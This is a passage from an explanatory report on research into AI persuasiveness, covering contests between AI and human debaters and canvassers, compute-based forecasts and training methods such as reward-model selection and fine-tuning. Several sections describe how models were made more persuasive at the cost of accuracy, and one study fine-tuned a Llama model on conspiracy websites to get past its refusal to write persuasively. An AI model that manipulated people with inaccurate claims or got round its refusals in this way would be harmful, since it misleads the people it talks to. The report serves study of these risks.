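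Liu and colleagues found a different explanation for Claude's success in their quiz. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14, but length did not clearly predict success once the researchers accounted for tone. The best predictor was the use of words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely". The researchers did not randomly assign these words, so their use may just correlate with other features of AI writing. Confident wording may also matter more in a quiz, where the person wants to know which of two answers is right, than in an argument about immigration.

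#### Accuracy

If the number of claims matters more than their truth, an AI could become more persuasive by making things up. In experiments from 2025, the instructions and training that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The UK's AI Security Institute, which helped run the experiments, cautions in *How do AI models persuade?* that this does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model told to produce as many facts as possible may run out of good ones.

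The 2026 results fit that more innocent explanation. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. An AI does not seem to need false claims to persuade better than humans, but these experiments give little reason to think that false claims would prevent it from doing so.

Newer models may be making more claims without any change in instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instruction as the 2025 experiments, on 60 of the same issues, and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in 2025. The newer model is the obvious explanation, but the study did not test older and newer models side by side.

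### Asking for money

Stating an opinion costs participants no money, so in their final study Hackenburg and colleagues gave them a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

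In the revised version of the paper, the AI raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did, or about 15 pence per person. In the June version, the lead was 10.8 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. In that version, people who talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more than those who had a neutral conversation, while people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

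This was a useful test because changing opinions and changing behaviour do not always go together. Hackenburg and colleagues found earlier that conversations full of information, which are good at shifting opinions, were less effective at getting people to take political action. The canvassers also had years of practice at canvassing for their own cause.

But the stakes were tiny, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants were giving away money they had only just received, and they could lose at most £1. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36.50 each to Save the Children. A canvasser's skill may lie in overcoming a stranger's reluctance to hand over bank details, and people feel little such reluctance about giving away a few pence. The study shows that the AI's advantage extends to a small real action, but it is still unclear whether it extends to a regular donation or a vote.

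### How fair the contests were

The most serious objection is that the AI may have won because it wrote five times as much as the debaters, who type much more slowly than they speak. They took 95 seconds to type 54 words, or about 34 words a minute. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, they would have said nearly 240 words in that time. An AI talking aloud would also have to keep to a speed people can follow. A spoken contest would therefore remove most of the difference in word count, and the tie with the restricted AI suggests that it might also remove most of the AI's lead.

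Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better by voice, on video or face to face, where rapport could matter more, but they cite two results as reasons for doubt. Political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Both results concern the value of seeing and hearing a person, and don't account for people speaking much faster than they type. The researchers' own explanation of their findings implies that this speed should matter a great deal. Nobody has yet run these contests in speech, so the evidence that AI persuades better than experts is limited to text.

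The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Canvassers and debaters usually are, so this did not put them at an unusual disadvantage, but the results cannot be extended to persuasion by friends, doctors or colleagues.

A subtler problem is that participants were paid about £12 an hour and had volunteered for a study that involved a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long, attentive exchanges would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. The human persuaders had the same paid audience, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But unpaid readers may not read seven messages of almost 300 words each, and losing their patience would hurt the AI more than a debater who writes three sentences at a time.

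In the first two studies, people were less likely to drop out before giving a final rating with the AI than with the human persuaders. That could have distorted the result if the people who left were unusually easy or hard to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated how far the missing answers could have shifted the comparison, and the AI stayed ahead even under the assumptions least favourable to it.

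Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a machine, either. If people start to dismiss arguments that they recognise as AI-generated, the advantage could shrink. The researchers reply that the evidence for this is weak so far, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people a chatbot is meant to persuade them does reduce its effect, so people may care more about the purpose of a message than about whether an AI wrote it.

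None of these objections accounts for the result in the setting where it was measured. The human persuaders were well paid, had time to prepare and could study the AI that had beaten them, but they still lost in every study where the AI could write freely.

### Who would benefit

Clark, whose newsletter called the results definitive, thinks the important question is who controls persuasive AI. If AI can out-persuade people, he argues, those who control it can change society. Leaving it to the market would probably make advertising and marketing far more effective, with unintended side effects. Reserving it for governments would be worse in some countries, because an authoritarian regime could use it to stay in power. He thinks societies will have to choose, and he counts inaction as a choice.

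Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways power could become more concentrated. Rich campaigns, companies and states might get better AI systems than their rivals. Or everyone might get the same systems, in which case rivals' advantages would roughly cancel out and AI suppliers would gain influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. The researchers also describe a more hopeful possibility, that cheap, skilled advocacy could help a small charity or a person without a lawyer much more than it helps an opponent who can already afford professionals.

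Clark's argument requires AI's advantage in text conversations to reach enough people and last long enough to affect real decisions. A lead of 4 to 6 points over skilled humans could decide a close vote if it lasted until polling day, but most of the AI's effect had gone when the researchers questioned participants from the 2026 contests again five to ten months later. His worry about control is strongest for companies whose assistants answer millions of questions a day, because they already have people's attention. A campaign would first have to find people willing to argue with its chatbot.

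## What follows if the measured trends continue

In the 2026 contests, AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated in 2025 that, if the trend from the British experiments continues, a model with ten times the training compute of that year's frontier models would move opinion 1.59 points more, and one with a hundred times as much would move it 3.19 points more.

Putting dates on these gains requires a growth rate for compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. That is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, so the trend would add

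1.59 × 0.70 ≈ 1.1 points a year.

The slope is less certain than the growth rate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth is fourfold to sixfold, which would mean 1.0 to 1.2 points a year. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.07 to 2.13, which would mean 0.75 to 1.5 points a year.

Epoch AI thinks its trends are likely to continue through 2030. If AI's persuasive effect grew by 1.1 points a year from May 2026, when the contests ended, it would reach about 18 points in the same kind of conversation by the end of 2030. Across the interval for that yearly gain, the effect would be between 16 and 20 points.

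These calculations are only illustrative because they combine results from different experiments. The slope comes from the British experiments of 2025, while the scores for humans and AI come from the 2026 contests. Those contests had a different kind of control group and used issues the debaters chose because they expected to argue them well.

### How far apart human persuaders are

In the contests, random laypeople moved opinion by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3. The difference of 3.6 points is small even compared with a shallow trend:

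3.6 / 1.59 ≈ 2.26 orders of magnitude of compute

2.26 / 0.70 ≈ 3.2 years.

An AI that started out as persuasive as an ordinary person would therefore catch up with the debaters, some of them world champions, in a little over three years. The slope's interval gives a range of 2.4 to 4.8 years. The human scores add more uncertainty, since the 3.6-point difference between ordinary people and the debaters could be off by as much as 2 points in either direction. If the target is the debaters' score after coaching, the difference is 5 points and the AI would need four and a half years.

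People within the same group differ even less, with a standard deviation between persuaders of about 0.7 points. If the trend continues, models would improve by that much with 2.8 times the compute, or about eight months of compute growth.

Doubling the AI's own effect is much harder. Adding another 12.9 points would take

12.9 / 1.59 ≈ 8.1 orders of magnitude,

which is about 130 million times as much compute. At 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, that would take 11.6 years. Over the slope's interval, it would take 6 to 12 orders of magnitude, or roughly 9 to 17 years.

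Money would probably run out first. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a figure that already accounts for chips getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. At that growth rate, a training run 3.2 years after Grok 4 would cost nearly $30 billion, which the largest technology companies could conceivably afford. A run 11.6 years after Grok 4 would cost about $1 quadrillion, several times annual world output.

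Even if the trend is shallow, AI can therefore become more persuasive than every group of humans in the contests and still be far from irresistible. Even an effect of 25.8 points would move someone who started at 40 on the scale to about 66 on average, so they would change sides but hold the new opinion only moderately.

AI's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning have risen much faster than its persuasiveness would under these trends. Chen and colleagues cite an increase from 54% to 93% between June 2024 and December 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Over the same 18 months, the dialogue trend would have raised persuasion by 1.7 points. If superhuman persuasion does come before superhuman general intelligence, as Altman forecast, the likely reason is that even expert humans are not much better than ordinary people at persuading strangers by text, so AI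 can overtake them without improving quickly.

### Flatter and steeper trends

The trend might also be flat for the models people use. Among commercial models, the slope was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval that included zero. If the slope were exactly zero, the AI's effect would stay at 12.9 points however large the models became, and the AI would still be 4.6 points ahead of the debaters.

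Static messages gave a steeper slope of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. This cannot directly replace the 1.59 slope, which is measured against compute, because compute also depends on the amount of training text.

If a developer uses ten times as many parameters and the same amount of text, compute also rises tenfold, and the slope is still 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the developer also uses ten times as much text, compute rises a hundredfold for the same 2.9 points, so the slope is 1.45 points per tenfold increase in compute.

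Two models from the British experiments show how much a forecast can depend on whether scale is measured by parameters or compute. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B has nine times as many parameters as Meta's Llama 3 8B, but it was trained on a fifth as much text and used only 1.8 times the compute. The static-message trend, which is based on parameters, implies that the Qwen model would be 2.8 points more persuasive, while the dialogue trend, which is based on compute, implies a difference of 0.4 points.

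Parameter count may be a better guide than the number of training tokens to how persuasive a model's static messages will be. In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues tried both as measures of model size and found that token count predicted persuasiveness far less well. But they did not vary the two separately, so their result does not show how much more persuasive a model would become if a developer used extra compute to increase one rather than the other.

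The table applies each slope to the two distances, assuming compute grows fivefold a year. The last two rows are the least reliable, because they apply a slope for written messages to scores from conversations.

| Trend | Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points per year | Years to cover the 3.6 points between laypeople and debaters | Years to add 12.9 points to the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
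| Dialogue, all models | 1.59 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 12 |
| Dialogue, low end of the interval | 1.07 | 0.75 | 4.8 | 17 |
| Dialogue, high end of the interval | 2.13 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Dialogue, commercial models only | 0.32 | 0.2 | 16 | 58 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | Never | Never |
| Static messages, more parameters but no more text | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Static messages, parameters and text growing equally | 1.45 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 13 |

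All the trends in the table except the flat one and the one for commercial models cover the human range within five years, but none doubles the AI's effect in less than six years.

### Whether compute will keep growing fivefold

The fivefold growth rate describes the models that use the most compute, which aren't always the best ones. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. According to the dialogue trend, tripling compute adds 0.8 points, while fivefold annual growth over those two and a half years would have added 2.8.

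GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier model. Epoch AI explains that new post-training methods could achieve the same general performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, and that OpenAI did not have time to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. If the dialogue trend held exactly, GPT-5 would be slightly less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, because developers could not keep expanding post-training so quickly for much more than a year.

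Growth in training compute could also slow for more lasting reasons. Part of it has come from longer training runs, whose length Epoch AI estimates has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year. Runs of more than about nine months probably make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and the gain in persuasion would fall from 1.1 points a year to 0.9. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

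The supply of chips may eventually limit how fast training compute grows. The top AI companies have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI compute because they still use only part of it. Epoch AI thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, or 0.40 orders of magnitude. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, the dialogue trend would add 0.6 points a year. Covering the human range would then take almost six years, and doubling the AI's effect would take about 20.

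The longer-term trend would give a less pessimistic figure of 1.0 points of persuasion a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. But AI used a tiny share of the world's chips during that period, so the average is weak evidence of what happens once AI companies are using most of them.

### Where the extrapolation fails

Compute explains only part of how AI became persuasive. In the 2026 contests, AI was 8.2 points ahead of random laypeople. If the dialogue trend of 1.1 points a year had also held in earlier years, AI would have overtaken them around 2018, but chatbots were still poor conversation partners in 2020. Post-training is the most obvious candidate for the rest of the improvement.

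Post-training can still change the result quickly. In a direct comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap of 3.50 points between two versions of GPT-4o, which opened in under eight months. On the measured trend, a gain that large would take about three years. The same researchers also used an algorithm to search their data for the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, personalization and post-training. In the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Growth in compute would take almost six years to add those 6.5 points.

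Progress of this kind need not be steady. A developer might find several such improvements in one year and none in the next, or a change that makes a model more useful at other tasks might make it less persuasive. The trend line reflects only the post-training that developers had done by 2025, so it cannot predict these changes.

#### Limits to the scale and to people

The opinion scale stops at 100, so no trend can continue forever. If participants start at 50 on average, the largest possible effect is 50 points, which AI would take another 33 years to reach at the dialogue trend's 1.1 points a year. The limit matters much sooner for people who already agree. In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with low initial support (at the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those with high support (at the 75th). They suggest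 this is partly because supporters have less room to move. As AI becomes more persuasive, more people will reach the top of the scale, and the average gain from each improvement will shrink.

Persuasive effects might also level off well before people's attitudes reach the end of the scale. In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues inferred a ceiling of about 12 points for static messages. AI has since passed 12 points in conversation, so this ceiling evidently does not apply to every format. Conversation may have its own ceiling, but the straight line that fitted the 2025 models does not show where it would be.

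#### Unknown compute

Nobody outside the companies can confidently place the 2026 models on the trend line. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly more than the estimate for Grok-3-beta in the British experiments. Either developers have slowed the growth of their training runs, or they have not published enough for outsiders to estimate the larger ones.

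It is also becoming less clear which compute to count toward a model's total. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. OpenAI probably spent more compute developing GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. A slope per tenfold increase in compute means little if one researcher counts only the final run and another also counts everything before it.

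#### Averages and extreme cases

All of these trends describe averages, which are a poor guide to how often AI transforms somebody's opinion. If individual shifts followed a bell curve with an average of 12.9 points and an assumed standard deviation of 20, about 3% of people would move by more than 50 points. Doubling the average would raise that share to about 11%. Keeping the average the same and increasing the standard deviation to 30 would have the same effect, which could happen if AI became much better at persuading some people and worse at persuading others.

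An AI could therefore become far more dangerous to a minority even if its average effect stayed the same. The average could also rise without the AI becoming more dangerous to that minority, if more people moved by a few points. Even an average of 25.8 points would not show that an AI was close to OpenAI's old "Critical" level, which meant being able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest.

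### What each forecast implied for 2025 and 2026

The 2024 prediction that the persuasiveness of static messages would reach a ceiling fits the 2025 models fairly well. In the British experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, static messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had about the same effect. GPT-4.5 had roughly 5.5 times GPT-4o's training compute, so at the static-message slope it would have been 1 to 2 points more persuasive, depending on how much of the extra compute went into parameters. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two models wrote their messages for different studies.

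Comparing the commercial chatbots of August and November 2025 provides a much weaker test. Three months of growth in compute should add only 0.3 points in conversation. After a rough correction for the change in participants, the improvement that Chen and colleagues measured was about 2 points on the same scale, but the margin of error included both 0.3 and zero. The newer chatbots also wrote more, with a median of 757 words per conversation, up from 614. If the number of claims rose in proportion, the relationship between claims and persuasion in the 2026 contests would imply a gain of 0.8 points from length alone.

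Reliably detecting a gain of 0.3 points would take about 80,000 people per generation of models, if individual shifts again have a standard deviation of 20. Waiting a full year would raise the expected gain to 1.1 points and reduce the number needed to about 5,200 per generation. Even then, researchers would need the developers' help to separate the effects of compute from those of post-training.

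The predictions for 2026 differ by trend, but they are too close together to test. The four commercial models in the last British study averaged 10.0 points with a mixture of instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to concentrate on information, as the AI was in the 2026 contests, did about 1.2 points better than the average condition. Adding the two gives a starting point of 11.2 points for spring 2025. A year later, a flat trend would still give 11.2 points, the dialogue trend 12.3 and the steepest version of the static-message trend 13.2.

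The AI in the contests averaged 12.9 points across the three policy studies and 13.9 in the first two. These results are closest to the two rising trends, but the 2026 conversations were longer and were about issues the debaters had chosen. Either difference could plausibly have added a point or two, so a flat trend remains possible.

Nobody could have predicted from the trends that AI would beat the debaters, because researchers had not measured elite debaters on the same scale. Altman's forecast implied that AI would overtake skilled humans early, but it did not imply any particular rate of improvement. Kokotajlo expected "gradual and slow" progress, which fits a gain of about 1 point a year quite well. Barnes thought highly persuasive systems might be possible between 2026 and 2031, but her reasons had little to do with larger models.

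## Whether reasoning or training for persuasion could break the trend

The trend line accounts only for training compute, whose growth should add about 1.1 points a year. Training a model to persuade, or having it reason before it replies, could break the trend in two ways. In the equation effect = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*), where *C* is training compute, a change that makes every model more persuasive by the same amount raises *a*, so persuasion jumps once and then grows at the old rate. A change that helps large models more than small ones raises *b*, so every further tenfold increase in compute adds more than 1.59 points. Researchers can tell these apart by making the same change to a small model and a large one and checking whether the large one gains more.

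Repeated jumps would also make persuasion grow faster, even if *b* stayed the same. If developers added 3.5 points every year on top of the gains from growing compute, AI's 12.9-point effect would double in less than three years instead of twelve.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than they project from a hundredfold increase in compute. They attribute the difference to post-training, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company was trying to make the model more persuasive or could repeat the gain.

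There is little sign of a second jump in the following year. Compute growth alone implied an effect of about 12.3 points in spring 2026, and another 3.5-point jump would have raised it to nearly 16. The AI in the 2026 contests averaged 12.9 points. Differences between the studies could explain a shortfall of one or two points, but probably not three.

### Copying successful conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade, using two methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, on 9,270 of the most persuasive dialogues from their first study. The gain was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

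One likely reason is that a conversation's success depends more on the participant than on the persuader. In the 2024 experiment, the persuasive effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If people's shifts in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier, differences between messages account for only about 3% of the variation (3.4² / 20²). If researchers selected dialogues in which people moved 20 points more than average, the messages in them would be only about 0.6 points more persuasive than average, and the rest of the difference would come from persuadable participants and chance. A model would therefore learn little from copying these dialogues.

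### Choosing the best of several replies

The second method used a reward model. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, partway through a conversation, how much the person would end up changing their mind. This method did not change the persuading model, which wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The software then sent the reply with the highest predicted effect.

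The reward model added an average of 2.32 points to the two open models. On the trend for open models, a gain that large would otherwise take nearly 20 times as much training compute. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Combining the reward model with supervised fine-tuning gave no clear extra benefit.

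On models that their developers had already post-trained, the gain was much smaller. It was close to zero in the second British study and 0.80 points in the third, or 0.63 on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A simple formula shows why that would matter. If the quality of the candidate replies follows a bell curve, then

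gain = *r* × *s* × *m*(*k*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true persuasiveness, *r* is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the truth, and *m*(*k*) is how many standard deviations the best of *k* candidates is above the average. For 12 candidates *m* is 1.63, for 100 it is 2.51, and for 1,000 it is 3.24. Writing 1,000 candidates instead of 12 would therefore only double the gain, and if all the candidates are nearly the same, no number of them will help much.

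The reward model seems to have raised persuasiveness without making it grow faster with model size. The most capable models gained least, so if anything it narrowed the gap between small and large models. Hackenburg and colleagues think their method could have done better. To keep their experiment clean, they had the reward model choose only among replies written under the same instruction. Letting it switch between instructions during a conversation would have given it a wider range of replies to choose from.

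### A second test on people

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues found almost the opposite in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). They measured attitude change in 835 Americans, each of whom read ten texts on issues such as statehood for Puerto Rico. They used an AI judge only to reject training settings that produced gibberish.

The persuader was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so the researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites to make it comply. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization, training it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favor the one that had changed more minds.

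Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the average attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, or by 0.30 standard deviations. The persuasive effect more than doubled once the 0.056 change from neutral texts is subtracted from both figures. Preference optimization raised the average only to 0.185, which is not a statistically significant difference from 0.178. However, the sample was small enough that the researchers could have missed a gain of up to about 0.24 standard deviations.

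The two teams' results on fine-tuning may be compatible. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model that had just been trained to write like a conspiracy website, so training it to write proper arguments could easily help. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold a sensible conversation. The newer study also calls for caution because the researchers did not preregister it and GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, whereas Argyle and colleagues had found that single messages by GPT-4 shifted attitudes by several points.

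### Instructions and their cost in accuracy

The easiest way to make a model more persuasive is to give it a persuasion strategy in the prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven more specific ones. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, and the next best instruction added 1.37. Some techniques that work for human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing personal experiences.

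The information instruction helped GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more than it helped the older GPT-4o. Better post-training may therefore help a model make better use of a good instruction, so the two improvements can reinforce each other. But combining them can also make a model less persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the same instruction nearly halved GPT-5's effect.

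Most of the successful changes made the models' claims less accurate:

| Change | Change in persuasive effect, in points | Change in share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Information instruction | +2.29 (average over all models) | −16 (GPT-4o, March 2025 version) |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
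| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up facts, compared with the information instruction | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.5 |

An algorithm predicted which combinations of model, instruction and training would be most persuasive, and 29.7% of the claims in those combinations were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Inventing facts on purpose did not make the models more persuasive (last row of the table), which suggests that the falsehoods are a by-product.

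Training on people's reactions alone is unlikely to correct a persuader's false claims. In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how far participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A reward model trained on such reactions would get no signal to penalize false claims, so a developer who wants an honest persuader would have to check facts separately and reward accuracy.

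### Whether the gains could compound

Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model in a single round, to pick the best of 12 replies from models that stayed the same. With reinforcement learning, a developer would adjust the persuading model after each batch of conversations so that it wrote high-scoring replies more often. Replies as good as the earlier best of 12 would become typical. The developer could then collect new conversations, retrain the reward model and repeat. The gains would continue as long as each round produced some replies better than the last round's.

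Another 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000 at the £12 an hour paid to participants in the 2026 contests. Checking progress would be harder than paying for the conversations, because a developer would need about 25,000 people in each group to detect an improvement of half a point from one round to the next, on the same assumptions as before.

The developer would also have to decide what to reward. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after talking to an AI. Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, the effects on supporting a petition and on signing it were almost uncorrelated (0.05). In a second study of eight strategies, the information strategy changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least, by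 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that combined all the others increased it by 23.7 points. A model trained only on opinion ratings could therefore get better at changing attitudes for many rounds without getting better at making people act.

Rewarding lasting change would also mean waiting for follow-up surveys, and about 30% of participants in the three policy contests did not answer the one Hackenburg and colleagues sent. Companies with popular chatbots have far more conversations than any research team, but ordinary users do not rate their opinions before and after a chat, and there is no control group. Sales or donations would be easier to record than changes in opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts from the contests, partly because others could use transcripts with recorded outcomes to train persuasive models.

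#### Practice on artificial listeners

Developers could avoid the cost of human feedback by training against other AI models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning made a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters significantly better at persuading another Llama model, though it remained behind frontier models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a more detailed reward. After every turn, the software infers the simulated listener's beliefs from the probabilities the listener assigns to possible answers, so the persuader learns which reply made a difference without waiting for the conversation to end.

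Messages that persuade a model may not persuade a person. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to talk each other out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. In one test, the persuaders succeeded 46.3% of the time with their ordinary messages. Adding random tokens to the messages raised the success rate to 61.6%, and repeatedly stating the conclusion raised it to 70.9%. A persuader trained on such listeners could learn to pad its messages, which would probably annoy a human reader. Until somebody tests the trained models on people, gains against simulated listeners are poor evidence that the trend measured in people will break.

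### Why reasoning might matter

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before it answers. This has helped AI a great deal in mathematics and programming, and it could help with persuasion in two ways. The model could plan ahead, asking a question now so it can use the answer three turns later. It could also use "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what other people know and want, to work out which of 20 possible facts the listener lacks and would care about.

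Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 can do this. In their game, a target chooses among three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. Suppose the target initially prefers proposal C and the persuader wants the target to choose A. If the persuader reveals everything, the target will choose B. The target will choose A only if the persuader reveals the right two effects and withholds the other two.

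The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in half of the conditions, and had to ask in the others. In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the proposal that best fitted its values. In the second, people played the target with values that the researchers gave them, and in the third, people used their own values. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

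| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Rational bot | Visible | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | Visible | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | Visible | 54% | 94% |

When o3 had to discover the bot's preferences, it did no better than chance, which the researchers put at 7.5% to 10%. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders (4.7 versus 6.1 per game) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5), often including ones it should have withheld.

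The same habit worked on human targets. In the second experiment, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game when it could not see the target's values, yet it still won about half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the bot in 2% of those games. People were easier to persuade partly because they said what they wanted without being asked, and they may have been willing to choose the persuader's proposal when two suited them equally well. Their choices were almost never worse for them than the bot's would have been, so o3 was not simply tricking them.

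The samples are small, especially in the last experiment, where the 94% comes from 18 games. The researchers also excluded more than 40% of the games in each of the two experiments with human targets, because the target's first choice did not match the target's values. The differences between o3 and the human persuaders were significant only when the target's knowledge and values were visible. Even so, the first experiment is good evidence that o3 had trouble planning around a listener it knew nothing about, and the other two suggest that this hardly reduced its success at persuading people.

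That fits the 2026 contests, in which the AI won by giving everyone a great deal of information. Its lead over the experts probably did not depend on hidden reasoning, because it replied in less than a second on average, which left little time for any.

### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

There is very little evidence on whether reasoning itself makes AI more persuasive to people. Moore and colleagues did not include a model that answers without reasoning, and no published experiment appears to have switched one model's reasoning on and off and measured the effect on people's opinions. In OpenAI's test with old Reddit posts, GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, scored in roughly the same range as o1 and o3-mini, which do. That comparison is only indirect, because the models differ in many other ways.

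Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of switching reasoning on and off, but only with AI listeners. When the persuader's reasoning was hidden, as it usually is in a chatbot, switching it on changed the success rate by −8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. Showing the reasoning to the listener raised the success rate by 21 points on average, but the test with random tokens suggests that much of this gain came from the added length. Reasoning had a more consistent effect when listeners used it, making them less likely to abandon a correct answer.

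The trend could still steepen. Reasoning could improve with scale until a model can plan a conversation well, but the standard experiment might not reveal it, because a model that can send 300 words at a time has little need to choose among its facts. The advantage of planning should be easier to see when messages have to be short, a condition under which AI only tied with the coached debaters in the 2026 contests. If a model that reasons before each message could beat them with the same number of words, while the same model without reasoning could not, that would be the first direct evidence that planning makes AI more persuasive to people.

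## Whether personalization or repeated contact could break the trend

Kokotajlo's imagined persuader recognises what type of person it is talking to and comes back a week later with its main argument. In most experiments, the persuader has no information about the participant and talks to them about an issue only once. If familiarity makes AI much more persuasive, a trend measured in single conversations with strangers will underestimate how persuasive AI can be.

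Personalization means fitting arguments to what the persuader knows about an individual. Political campaigns already do this crudely through microtargeting, which means sending different advertisements to different groups of voters. Campaigns have been limited by the work of profiling people and writing a version for each of them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that a language model can do both with little labor, citing research in which AI inferred people's traits from their Facebook likes and posts. But personalization helps only if different people respond to different arguments, and researchers disagree about how much people's responses differ.

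*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* gave early support to the idea that personalization could make AI more persuasive. In seven small studies, appeals that ChatGPT tailored to people's personality, politics or moral values shifted their attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. Few studies comparing AI directly with human persuaders have tested personalization. Hölbling and colleagues reviewed these comparisons in 2025 and found only one that explicitly used it.

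### Six facts about an opponent

Salvi and colleagues ran ten-minute written debates with 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024. Software paired each participant with GPT-4 or another participant, then assigned a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

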